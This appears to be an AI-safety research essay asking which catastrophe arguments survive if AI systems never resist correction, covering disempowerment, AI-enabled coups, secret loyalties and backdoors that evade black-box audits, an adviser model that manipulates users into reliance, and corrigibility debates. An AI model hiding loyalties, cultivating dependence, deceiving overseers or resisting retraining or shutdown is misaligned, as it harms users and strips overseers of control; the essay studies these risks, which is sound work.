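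Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to occur despite these differences. He also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a "social singularity", an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop its development.

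This is a serious gap in the gradual accounts, but conflict doesn't guarantee a good result. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but expect AI surveillance to let states prevent it. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. A strike also hurts an employer only while the employer still needs the strikers. If AI systems never resist correction, protesters have a better chance, because a movement that won control of the government would also control its AI systems.

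### What real conversations show

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that AI was weakening people's judgement. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three dangers: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test because the scale has only four levels.

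Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

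Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky conversations became more common, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations above average, so training on the ratings could reinforce the behaviour. However, the researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and its scores neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such responses.

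The study shows that some people willingly hand their judgement to an AI and like the result. It is much weaker evidence about whole societies, because it covers one company's product, looks at conversations one at a time, and has no comparison with advice from friends or websites. Somebody who lets Claude write a break-up message can still vote, strike and pay taxes. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they describe a possible link between the two: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully.

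### An adviser that gains from being trusted

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a user's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of conversation:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the latest message increases users' reliance on the adviser, and δ is how quickly that reliance fades. The adviser tries to win users' approval, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round, it can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that increases reliance.

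In Oberman's numerical example, building reliance lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points in the current round. If the user starts with no reliance, it also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, but the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. The later gains from the first such message are worth about 0.097 points in a 15-round conversation and about 0.102 in a 16-round conversation. The extra round therefore makes the message worthwhile, with no change in the adviser's goal.

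If the conversation never ended, the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. Checking each message wouldn't reveal the problem, because each has only a small effect. A fixed limit on reliance would cap the control a user could lose from then on, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice the user had already followed. Even the strong version allows all this, because the adviser seeks only approval.

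The result depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval. The high ratings in the Claude study are consistent with that assumption but don't establish it. Oberman also says his guarantee is "per-relationship, not systemic". The officials who would enforce a limit on reliance may rely on AI advisers themselves, and the model doesn't cover that case.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to describing the central mechanism. In its model, AI systems compete to spread, and copies of the same system tend to fail together. If people choose to restore the systems that helped them, helping people becomes an advantage. That advantage disappears once AI can restore itself, or once people stop checking which systems deserve help. People may well stop, because the burden of checking falls on the person who does it while everyone shares the benefit.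 This supports the logic of the third claim, but the model describes the behavior of AI rather than governments, and nobody has tested it on real institutions.

### Would the loss be permanent if every system obeyed?

A loss of influence is permanent disempowerment, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, only if people can't realistically reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", and their explanation doesn't depend on AI systems refusing correction. But obedience makes recovery much easier. Suppose a parliament has spent 50 years approving whatever its AI systems proposed. If it kept its legal authority, it could vote to change their instructions, and every system would comply that day.

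People might never ask for that vote because they had learned not to want it from AI-made culture designed only to sell advertising. But this change in values would have to last through every later generation, crisis and dispute.

People might instead want the vote but have no way to get it, because somebody else holds the authority to instruct the systems. The loss could last a very long time, but most people would have lost their power to a few others rather than to AI. Those few would lose power too only if they also gave up control, or if the law left nobody entitled to give orders. Absolute disempowerment could also become permanent if people died for lack of food or water before they regained any authority.

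The claim that most people could lose their influence over institutions therefore *stands* under both versions of the assumption. The claim that humanity as a whole would lose that influence forever is *weakened*, because someone could usually still give an order that the systems would follow. This second claim is slightly stronger under the weak version, in which systems could hide from their nominal rulers how little those rulers controlled.

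## Obedient systems used by people to seize power

People can lose influence without anyone planning it, but someone can also take it from them deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The AI systems in their scenarios obey somebody, so the danger depends on whose corrections they accept.

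A coup often begins with someone who is entitled to correct the systems involved. For example, a president who lawfully commands the army may order it to arrest the legislature. If the army's AI systems never resist correction, they will accept retraining if the president orders it beforehand.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power and told an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Anyone who attempts a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, so enough refusals can stop it.

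In the first mechanism Davidson and his co-authors describe, AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, and a head of state could then replace those people with systems loyal only to the head of state. The head of state wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions can be enough for a coup if other units stay out of it.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is about 12%. If copies of one AI model replace all 20 officers and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply rises to about 90%, because the copies will probably all make the same choice. Whoever trains the model can also reduce that 10% in advance.

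AI would solve another old problem for dictators. Their most capable generals are also the best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities and end up with badly run states. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) argues that dictators could use AI to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them, but he doubts that this will go smoothly. He retells a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a paranoid king merges with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams conspire against him. If AI systems never resisted correction, a dictator would have much less to fear from them.

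Obedient systems that help a leader seize power act against the constitution and most of the public, but they aren't misaligned in the usual sense, because they do what the leader intends.

### Loyalty that nobody else knows about

The second mechanism is a secret loyalty, in which a system serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. For example, the head of an AI company could train military robots that pass every security test and help with a coup after the army deploys them. If the company uses AI to build its next models, a system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into them.

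*AI Integrity* (2026) describes three ways to subvert a model: systematic political bias, simple backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. A backdoor has a fixed trigger. For example, a drone might work normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield, then fail to fire. A secret loyalty is more flexible, because the system looks for ways to help whoever it secretly serves, even in situations nobody planned for.

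*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first test models built to have limited loyalties of this kind. The loyalties could get past auditors who question a model without seeing inside it. The researchers also tried hiding the poisoned training examples among ordinary ones, with as few as 1 in 32 (3.125%) poisoned. An auditor who read 100 random examples at that level would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but might not recognise it. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could build the more flexible kind of loyalty.

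A secretly loyal system is aligned with the person who planted the loyalty and misaligned with its official developer and its users. Secret loyalty is the only one of the three mechanisms that the no-resistance assumption clearly weakens. Under the strong version, a system wouldn't hide its loyalty from authorized auditors to escape retraining. A simple backdoor could remain, though, because a drone that has never seen the marker isn't hiding anything to avoid correction. Under the weak version, the loyalty could stay hidden, but the robots would still halt if their lawful commander ordered them to in time. The plotters would have to capture that commander first or finish before the order came.

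### Exclusive access to the strongest models

In the third mechanism, a few people in a government or an AI company could have sole use of models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could use this advantage to gain power gradually until they were able to stage a coup. This wouldn't require any hidden training. The models would be aligned with their controllers, and everyone else would lack comparable systems to defend themselves with.

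In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) warns that a company could gain unprecedented power even if misalignment weren't an issue, especially if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Cotra expects countries to depend increasingly on AI to protect themselves from other AI. The leading American companies are now within a few months of one another, which limits what any of them could do alone. But if the leader's research became ten times faster before its rivals' did, three months at that speed would give it 30 months of progress at the old pace.

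In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of that figure. In the likeliest route or two, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly, nonplus thinks, because a company would still have to get past its own government.

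These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. They come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The 23% is therefore mainly useful as evidence that someone who has worked through the routes can still see a large risk even after assuming alignment is solved.

### Refusing a task and resisting correction

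A system that never resists correction can still refuse tasks. Suppose a national police force uses an AI system to run its surveillance drones. The evening before parliament votes on whether to remove the interior minister, the minister orders the system to find twelve opposition legislators so that officers can detain them. The system refuses and explains that the order is illegal.

The minister then tells technicians to shut the system down, and it shuts down. It doesn't copy itself to another server, lock the technicians out, or report false locations to hide its refusal and avoid retraining, any of which would have been resisting correction. Overnight, the technicians retrain it on examples that treat such orders as lawful, and in the morning it finds the legislators.

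A coup may be easier if AI systems never resist correction. Human police officers who refused a minister's orders could keep refusing, and the minister would have to persuade or replace them one by one. If an AI system accepts every change from people entitled to make it, the minister needs only the cooperation of whoever controls its training.

The refusal still delayed the plotters by a night, during which a technician might have warned the legislators or declined to do the retraining. If the law required three people to approve any change to the system, and each had a 10% chance of refusing, the change would go through 73% of the time. That is a weaker check than 20 officers, but a legislature could require approval from more people, including a judge, and have every change recorded where the plotters couldn't delete it.

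The assumption also removes one reason for plotters to hesitate. According to one comment on *AI-enabled coups*, people who attempt such a coup have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, which makes it very easy for misaligned systems to keep that power. This risk might lead a cautious general to give up the plan, but if AI systems never resisted correction, the general could count on getting the power.

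### Should a system be able to say no?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to a complaint that AI safety researchers claim to be right whatever an AI does. If it fights attempts to change its values, they call it dangerous, and if it doesn't, they say anyone could easily turn it evil. The essay defends corrigibility, but the conflict behind the complaint is real. Developers need to be able to change a system's values because they make mistakes, but the same ability lets a bad developer remove good values.

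Max Harms would accept the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power in order to reduce the risk of AI resisting correction. In an interview for *80,000 Hours*, he proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, with no moral values and no separate aim of being harmless. He argues that any other goal can give a system a reason to resist correction. Corrigibility is also a simpler target than human values, so training may come closer to it. A system that is nearly corrigible should also help people fix its remaining flaws.

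The drawback is that such a system would do terrible things on command. If the people it answers to told it to build a bioweapon, Harms expects it would check several times that they understood the consequences and then build one. He accepts that misuse is probably the greatest flaw in the proposal. He lists other dangers, such as a company releasing the system before it is truly corrigible, or an operator misunderstanding its warning and going ahead.

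Harms has since become more pessimistic about parts of his plan. He found that his mathematical definition of corrigibility would reward a system for ruining the world, and he withdrew it. He also expects that without a much better theory of how AI minds work, developers would soon run out of visible faults to correct, well before the system was safe. He still thinks corrigibility is the most promising target, but would prefer nobody build such a system until people are better at alignment.

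The opposing view is that AI systems should refuse some requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, points out that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also prohibits a few things whatever the instructions, including helping with the most extreme attempts to seize power, and Claude can always obey these prohibitions by doing nothing.

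The document combines this with a strong form of non-resistance. Claude may act as a conscientious objector, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage its work or try to escape when a legitimate authority wants to pause or retrain it. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson think the choice between obedient and ethical systems matters for how well the future goes, partly because it affects whether AI systems would help with a coup.

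*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* criticises the decision to mix corrigibility with other values. Critics of the mixture also doubt that refusing to help will remain distinct from resisting. At present, engineers can retrain a model that declines to help them. But if AI systems come to do nearly all the training work, and all refuse to help change their values, people may have no other way to change them. An open refusal would then have much the same effect as sabotage. One suggested remedy is to keep a few purely corrigible systems, with filters against misuse, that could retrain the others. That would restore people's control, but anyone planning a coup would then try to capture those systems.

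A system that refuses also has to judge who is entitled to correct it. Anthropic's document says that if someone steals Claude or a faction inside the company bypasses its official procedures, Claude no longer has to support their corrections. This is consistent with the no-resistance assumption, because those people aren't entitled to make changes. But a system that mistook its real owners for such a faction would resist a legitimate order. The document judges legitimacy by whether people gain power by fair methods, remain accountable and act openly. These tests would settle the case of the police drones, but they are harder to apply to a government that first changes the law.

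Harms's argument is the stronger one if a system's other values are likely to make it resist correction. If the system certainly won't resist, his main objection to those values no longer applies, and the ability to refuse only makes it somewhat less useful. Systems that sometimes refuse are therefore better under the no-resistance assumption, although their refusals will need protection from whoever controls the training.

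### Misuse by outsiders

People outside governments and AI companies can misuse obedient systems too. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make their own plans, but a person can supply the planning. A criminal group could use an AI system that is excellent at hacking but has no aims of its own, and the group's members could decide which networks to attack and when to hide. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, similarly had no strategy of its own and carried out a plan that the people who built and released it had spent years developing.

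Governments already use licences, inspections and policing to manage dual-use technologies that can be deadly if misused, such as nuclear technology and microbiology. These methods may work less well for advanced AI, which is useful for far more purposes than a missile or a virus, so it is hard to ban dangerous uses without banning valuable ones. Anyone who obtains a model can also copy it almost for free. This makes control harder, but it also gives defenders cheap copies and makes exclusive access less likely.

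Assuming that AI systems never resist correction does nothing to reduce the danger of people using them to seize power. A criminal who runs a stolen model on private computers won't order it to stop, and nobody else may be able to reach it. The danger can be large even if it is ordinary, though the objection is right that people already know much of what to do about it. Human planners have to communicate, buy equipment and trust one another, which gives investigators evidence to find, and one person can direct only so many systems.

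### Could a coup last forever?

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power alone isn't a catastrophe. Anyone who claims it is must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. On the first point, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if a few people controlled AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, they would have more power than anyone in history, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much.

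The usual ways of ending a dictatorship would fail because they depend on other people. Past dictatorships ended when guards deserted, crowds filled the streets, a foreign army invaded or the dictator died without a capable heir. AI guards wouldn't desert, and they could stop a protest before it grew. A ruler whose AI was far ahead of every other country's would have little to fear from an invasion.

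The ruler's death is a harder problem for the regime, though the AI systems would then obey the next person with authority over them. Obedience makes the regime easier to end, because a ruler couldn't use the systems to bind every successor, and a single successor who had a change of heart could restore elections. The regime would last forever only if every successor refused to do so, which is a lot to assume. But if a ruler killed the rest of humanity, nobody would be left to benefit from a change of heart.

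The argument that people could use obedient AI to seize power *stands* under both versions of the assumption. It becomes stronger when the would-be rulers already control the systems. The part about secret loyalties is *weakened*, especially under the strong version.

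## How the arguments compare and how much risk remains

If AI systems never resist correction, a human coup that relies on them gets easier, while a takeover by the systems themselves becomes very hard. The other arguments fall between these two. Several of the seven cases contain more than one argument, and because the verdicts on these differ, I separate them, which gives thirteen arguments in total. The speeds and endpoints in the table are rough judgements.

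| Argument | Step of correction that fails | Must an AI obstruct it? | Weak version | Strong version | Speed | Worst plausible endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a power-seeking AI | Carrying out | Yes | Weakened | Falls | Months to years | Extinction |
| Influence-seeking AI that exploits a crisis | Carrying out | Yes | Weakened | Falls | Days to weeks | Permanent disempowerment |
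| Cascade of shared faults | Repairing | No | Weakened | Weakened | Hours to weeks | Collapse |
| Optimising the wrong measure | Noticing, understanding | Partly | Weakened | Weakened | Years to decades | Permanent disempowerment |
| Irreversible act | Deciding in time, repairing | No | Stands | Stands | Seconds to days | Extinction |
| Production web | Deciding | Partly | Weakened | Weakened | Years | Extinction |
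| Dependence on a harmful system | Deciding | No | Stands | Stands | Years to decades | Collapse |
| Most people lose influence | Deciding | No | Stands | Stands | Decades | Disempowerment of most people |
| All of humanity loses influence forever | Deciding | No | Weakened | Weakened | Decades or longer | Permanent disempowerment |
| Build-up of smaller harms | Understanding | No | Stands | Stands | Decades | Collapse |
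| Coup with obedient systems | Deciding | No | Stands | Stands | Days to years | Permanent rule by a few |
| Coup with secretly loyal systems | Noticing | Partly | Weakened | Weakened | Days, after long preparation | Permanent rule by a few |
| Misuse by outsiders | Deciding, carrying out | No | Stands | Stands | Days to months | Extinction |

Only two arguments fail, and they are also the only ones whose verdict changes between the weak and strong versions. Both depend on a system blocking people who are trying to carry out a correction. Outsiders with a stolen model can also block a correction, but they don't need the model's help. Most of the other cases would be easier to manage if systems never hid their faults to escape correction, but not by enough to change the verdict.

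No argument is defeated if the catastrophe it describes happens because people don't decide to correct the systems, since having obedient systems doesn't make anyone order a correction. Most of the weakened arguments describe harm that could happen without any resistance but that people could probably reverse afterwards if the systems obeyed them.

Apart from those that involve a human wrongdoer, the arguments that still hold describe catastrophes that happen either too fast for an order to arrive in time or so slowly that people may never want to give one. A takeover falls between the two. It lasts long enough for people to give orders and see the systems ignore them, which the assumption rules out. Jedlička divides the literature into gradual scenarios and sudden takeovers, but that division doesn't settle which arguments still hold, because only some sudden catastrophes require the systems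 to resist.

The assumption also changes which kinds of catastrophe remain. Extinction is the worst outcome in four rows of the table. Two of those four arguments still hold, and both require something like an engineered pandemic. In most of the other arguments, the outcome is societal collapse or people surviving without power.

An argument can still hold without describing a likely route to an existential catastrophe, and the argument from dependence is an example. Counting the arguments that hold also doesn't measure how much risk remains, because the two that fail might account for most of the total risk.

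### What existing classifications show about resistance

In 2022, a Google DeepMind team sorted arguments about misaligned AI by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which training rewards behaviour that a competent, well-meaning system wouldn't choose. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is good but the system competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The two paths are misaligned power-seeking and interactions between many systems.

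Resistance to correction is mostly part of the path to catastrophe rather than its causes. Five of the arguments, including Carlsmith's, Cotra's and Part II of Christiano's, combine both causes with power-seeking, and so does the account the team finds most plausible. Assuming that systems never resist correction rules out most of the power-seeking path but doesn't remove the causes, so a system that has learned the wrong goal will keep it until somebody retrains it. The team describes the other path as interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace, which doesn't require any system to refuse an order.

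In Richard Ngo's argument, resistance can matter during training as well. According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, Ngo expects training to reinforce some desired values, such as honesty, but also cheats, such as sounding persuasive, and generally useful strategies, such as gaining power. Good oversight can remove the cheats and the power-seeking, but only until the system understands how its own training works. Ngo concludes that developers would have to instil the right goals from the start, because a capable system wouldn't let anyone change them later. If systems never resist correction, developers can keep trying to correct those goals later.

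The 2022 scheme concentrates on risks with a technical source. It leaves out poor human decisions about how to use AI, so it doesn't cover coups or terrorism. This omission may make power-seeking look like a larger part of the problem than it is.

Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover stories using three main variables: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. None of these variables measures whether the systems resist correction. The production web and Part II of Christiano's argument are both slow stories about many systems, but only Part II depends entirely on systems that people can't get rid of. Clarke and Martin also define a takeover as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions, and people could let that happen without any conflict.

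They expect catastrophe to become irreversible sooner in stories where the systems' goals are further from what people want. A system that has to look good on many different human measures must be very sophisticated before it can take control unnoticed, while one that only maximises output doesn't have to look good on them.

Under the no-resistance assumption, this order may reverse. A system with a crude goal does visible damage early, so people have more chances to order a correction, which the system will accept. A system whose goal closely resembles what people want may go uncorrected for decades. People still have to be willing to stop the crude system, and in the production web scenario they aren't.

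Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the dangers into four areas according to who, if anyone, is at fault:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs maintenance.
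- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing one person or one system wouldn't prevent it.

The assumption applies directly only to misalignment, and only to part of it. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned even if it causes harm openly, or if it confidently gives answers it knows are wrong. A system can do either without resisting correction.

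Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary precautions such as testing and staged release work well against mistakes. If they are right, irreversible acts by systems that mean no harm should add fairly little to the total risk. They set structural risks aside because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Several of the arguments in which people never decide to act concern structural risks.

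*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity could survive into four safeguards, and humanity perishes only if all four fail. The science might be too hard for AI ever to become extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any that do have such a goal, which the paper calls oversight.

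The assumption largely takes care of disabling a system, and its strong version helps with detection. In one of their examples, each safeguard has a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed, so the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If the assumption raised the chance that oversight works to 90%, the total would fall to 1.25%. (The 90% is only an illustration.)

A figure very close to 100% would be hard to justify, because Cappelen and colleagues' main objections to oversight don't involve resistance. Human inspectors make mistakes, and systems may develop new abilities before anyone has a reliable way to check them. Small risks also add up over the thousands of years they consider. A 0.1% annual chance of destruction, for example, becomes about 86% over 2,000 years.

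Their total also leaves out cases where AI systems hold political control but people can still make meaningful choices about their own lives. So it misses some of the slow losses of influence that the assumption does least to rule out.

### What a 2020 survey implies

These classifications show where resistance matters, but not how likely each argument is to be right. The most direct evidence on that is an old survey, which Clarke and two colleagues sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among several explanations, and 75 replied.

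"Superintelligence" meant a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The table combines war and misuse, which were separate options in the survey. The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Explanation | Mean share | Least that might remain | Most that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Christiano's Part II | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Christiano's Part I | 18 | 0 | 18 |
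| War and misuse | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Other | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **101** | **26** | **69** |

Removing "Superintelligence" and Part II leaves 69 points, or about two thirds of the risk, which is probably too high. If systems never resist correction, much of the harm in Part I would no longer be permanent, and at least a few of the "other" scenarios were variations on the three stories that this assumption affects. Keeping half of Part I and two thirds of "other" would leave about 52 points, roughly half the total. The remaining risk might be slightly larger, since a superintelligent system could do irreversible harm before anyone ordered it to stop.

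The researchers disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. Each explanation got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 89% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least two explanations. Someone who gave 70% to "Superintelligence" would have at most 30% left for the others. The researchers also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Deception without resistance

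In a discussion of the 2022 Google DeepMind scheme, Rohin Shah guessed that the odds were perhaps 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. His guess seems to leave far less risk, since 1 in 21 such catastrophes, or about 5%, would then occur without it.

Much of the gap arises because Shah's 5% is a share of catastrophes from misalignment, while the two thirds is a share of all AI catastrophes. In the 2020 survey, "Superintelligence" and the two parts of Christiano's argument have 50 points between them, and Shah's estimate would leave about 2 of those. Adding the 26 points for war and misuse and the 25 for other scenarios gives about 53, which is still roughly half of the total.

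Deception also differs from resistance, since a system may deceive people only to get a better score, or may resist correction openly. If a quarter of the catastrophes with explicit deception involved no attempt to avoid correction, 6 in 21 (29%) would remain. Accounting for open resistance would lower that figure, because the assumption that systems never resist correction also removes catastrophes in which a system resists without deceiving anyone.

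Shah was replying to John Wentworth, who was surprised that so many people expected the main danger to come from a system that plans to deceive its operators to gain power. Wentworth thought Part I of Christiano's argument was more plausible. He argued that training on human feedback already rewards actions that mislead people, so a disaster doesn't require a system that reasons its way to deception. He thought a story with fewer assumptions should be considered more probable.

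Shah answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which is no help in preventing it. He wanted a story detailed enough to suggest a solution but still covering most of the probability of catastrophe. If a system knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. He also thought that if people prevented the catastrophes that involve explicit deception, the remaining risk from misalignment would be fairly low.

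Wentworth suggested two sources of the disagreement. He expected that an AI wouldn't need to be very far beyond human ability to wipe out or disempower humanity. He also expected training to produce habits that mislead people without any deliberate plan, much as people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. Researchers who looked inside such a system might find no thoughts about deceiving anyone. Shah agreed that such habits were plausible, but he still expected researchers to be able to detect the problem and couldn't see exactly how the habits would lead to catastrophe.

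Another participant asked whether deception without any wish for power could be an existential risk. Wentworth replied that companies would use AI to run most of the economy because it was profitable. Systems that happened to mislead people in ways that gained power would often make more money, so competition would favour them whether or not they intended this.

The no-resistance assumption makes this dispute more important. It doesn't rule out Wentworth's systems, because they don't deceive anyone in order to escape correction. But his point about fewer assumptions doesn't settle which story is likelier. His story would be at least as probable if it only dropped the plan to gain power, but it also adds a requirement that people never notice what is wrong or never act on it. If every system would accept correction, that failure has to last for a very long time. Shah's doubts about how such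 habits lead to catastrophe are therefore stronger under the assumption, at least for a *permanent* loss.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of the total risk don't show how much of it depends on systems resisting correction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its total from four separate probabilities, but according to the paper, apparently nobody had yet asked experts to estimate them.

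Estimates of the total risk also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so these estimates may include risks from other causes.

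Their priorities better indicate how they divide the risk. About 73% wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over, while the average response leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing misaligned takeover. In their essays for the meeting, they broadly agreed that risks from *aligned* AI could be as important as those from misalignment. In earlier interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), misaligned takeover was still the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster.

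This is suggestive, but people may want more work on a problem because it is neglected, rather than because they think it more likely. One attendee objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and put essays about human takeover on the reading list. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably formed their opinions earlier.

A larger study separates the risks, though it doesn't measure existential ones. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds so they could revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

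| Risk | With no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The risks overlap, so these percentages can't be added or converted directly into shares of the total risk. They suggest that experts don't regard misalignment as much more dangerous than misuse or concentrated power, at least over a few years. But a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction, and misalignment may account for more of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do.

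By contrast, AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* describes the argument about powerful AI agents with bad goals as the most suggestive, though not watertight. It says the arguments about AI empowering bad people raise the risk, "but not massively". Someone who agrees should expect the assumption that misaligned systems never resist correction to remove more than half of the total risk.

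Experts disagree partly about what AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The first camp already mostly believes that AI systems won't resist correction, so assuming this should barely change their estimates. For the second camp, the assumption removes the main reason to worry. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception is that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that slowly accumulate. An expert who worries mainly about structural harms should keep most of their estimate.

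If misaligned systems never resist correction, it seems reasonable to think that about half of the total risk remains, assuming it is divided roughly as the 2020 respondents divided it on average. For someone who thinks misalignment is nearly the whole problem and shares Shah's view of it, the remaining share should be much lower, perhaps 5% to 30%. These figures are shares of other people's guesses, and the recent surveys don't narrow them much.

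### More time for other catastrophes

Subtracting one route's share from the total slightly understates the remaining risk. A catastrophe can happen only once, so preventing an early takeover gives slower catastrophes more time to occur. For example, if a takeover in 2040 came before what would have been a permanent loss of influence in 2090, only the takeover would appear in a survey about what caused the catastrophe.

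Suppose *P* is the total chance of catastrophe over some period, and a constant share *s* of the risk at each moment comes from the routes that remain. If the routes are independent, removing the others leaves a chance of

1 − (1 − P)ˢ

If the total risk is 25% and half of it remains, the result is 13.4%, slightly more than the 12.5% from simple subtraction. If the total is 90%, the result is 68%, while simple subtraction gives 45%. The difference therefore matters mainly to people who put the total risk high. In the February 2026 survey, 9 of the 59 respondents put it at 70% or more.

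Extra time could also reduce the risk, because people would have longer to understand AI and prepare for its failures. Jedlička notes that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If people used the extra decades to slow that progress, the other catastrophes might never happen.

### Trusted systems in more places

People might also use AI differently if they knew that it would always accept correction. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safe systems aren't a stable outcome, because researchers will try to make them more powerful. Developers may also give up a little control in exchange for much more power. The argument is about how capable developers make AI, but it applies equally to how widely people use it.

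Suppose a country has 100 power stations and needs 80 of them to meet demand. It fears that AI might resist a shutdown, so it lets one model run only 10 stations. If a fault stops all 10, the other 90 can still meet demand. Once the country learns that the model always obeys, it lets the model run 60. The same fault now leaves only 40 stations working and causes a blackout, even though the model would accept any order to change. The engineers who used to run those 60 stations by hand may also have moved to other jobs.

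If the assumption halved the risk from each use of AI, doubling the number of uses would return the total risk to about its original level. Risks from dependence and shared faults may grow faster than use does, because each new use can also remove a fallback for the others. The power stations are an example, since the first 10 caused no blackout. Trust would also make obedient systems more attractive to anyone planning a coup.

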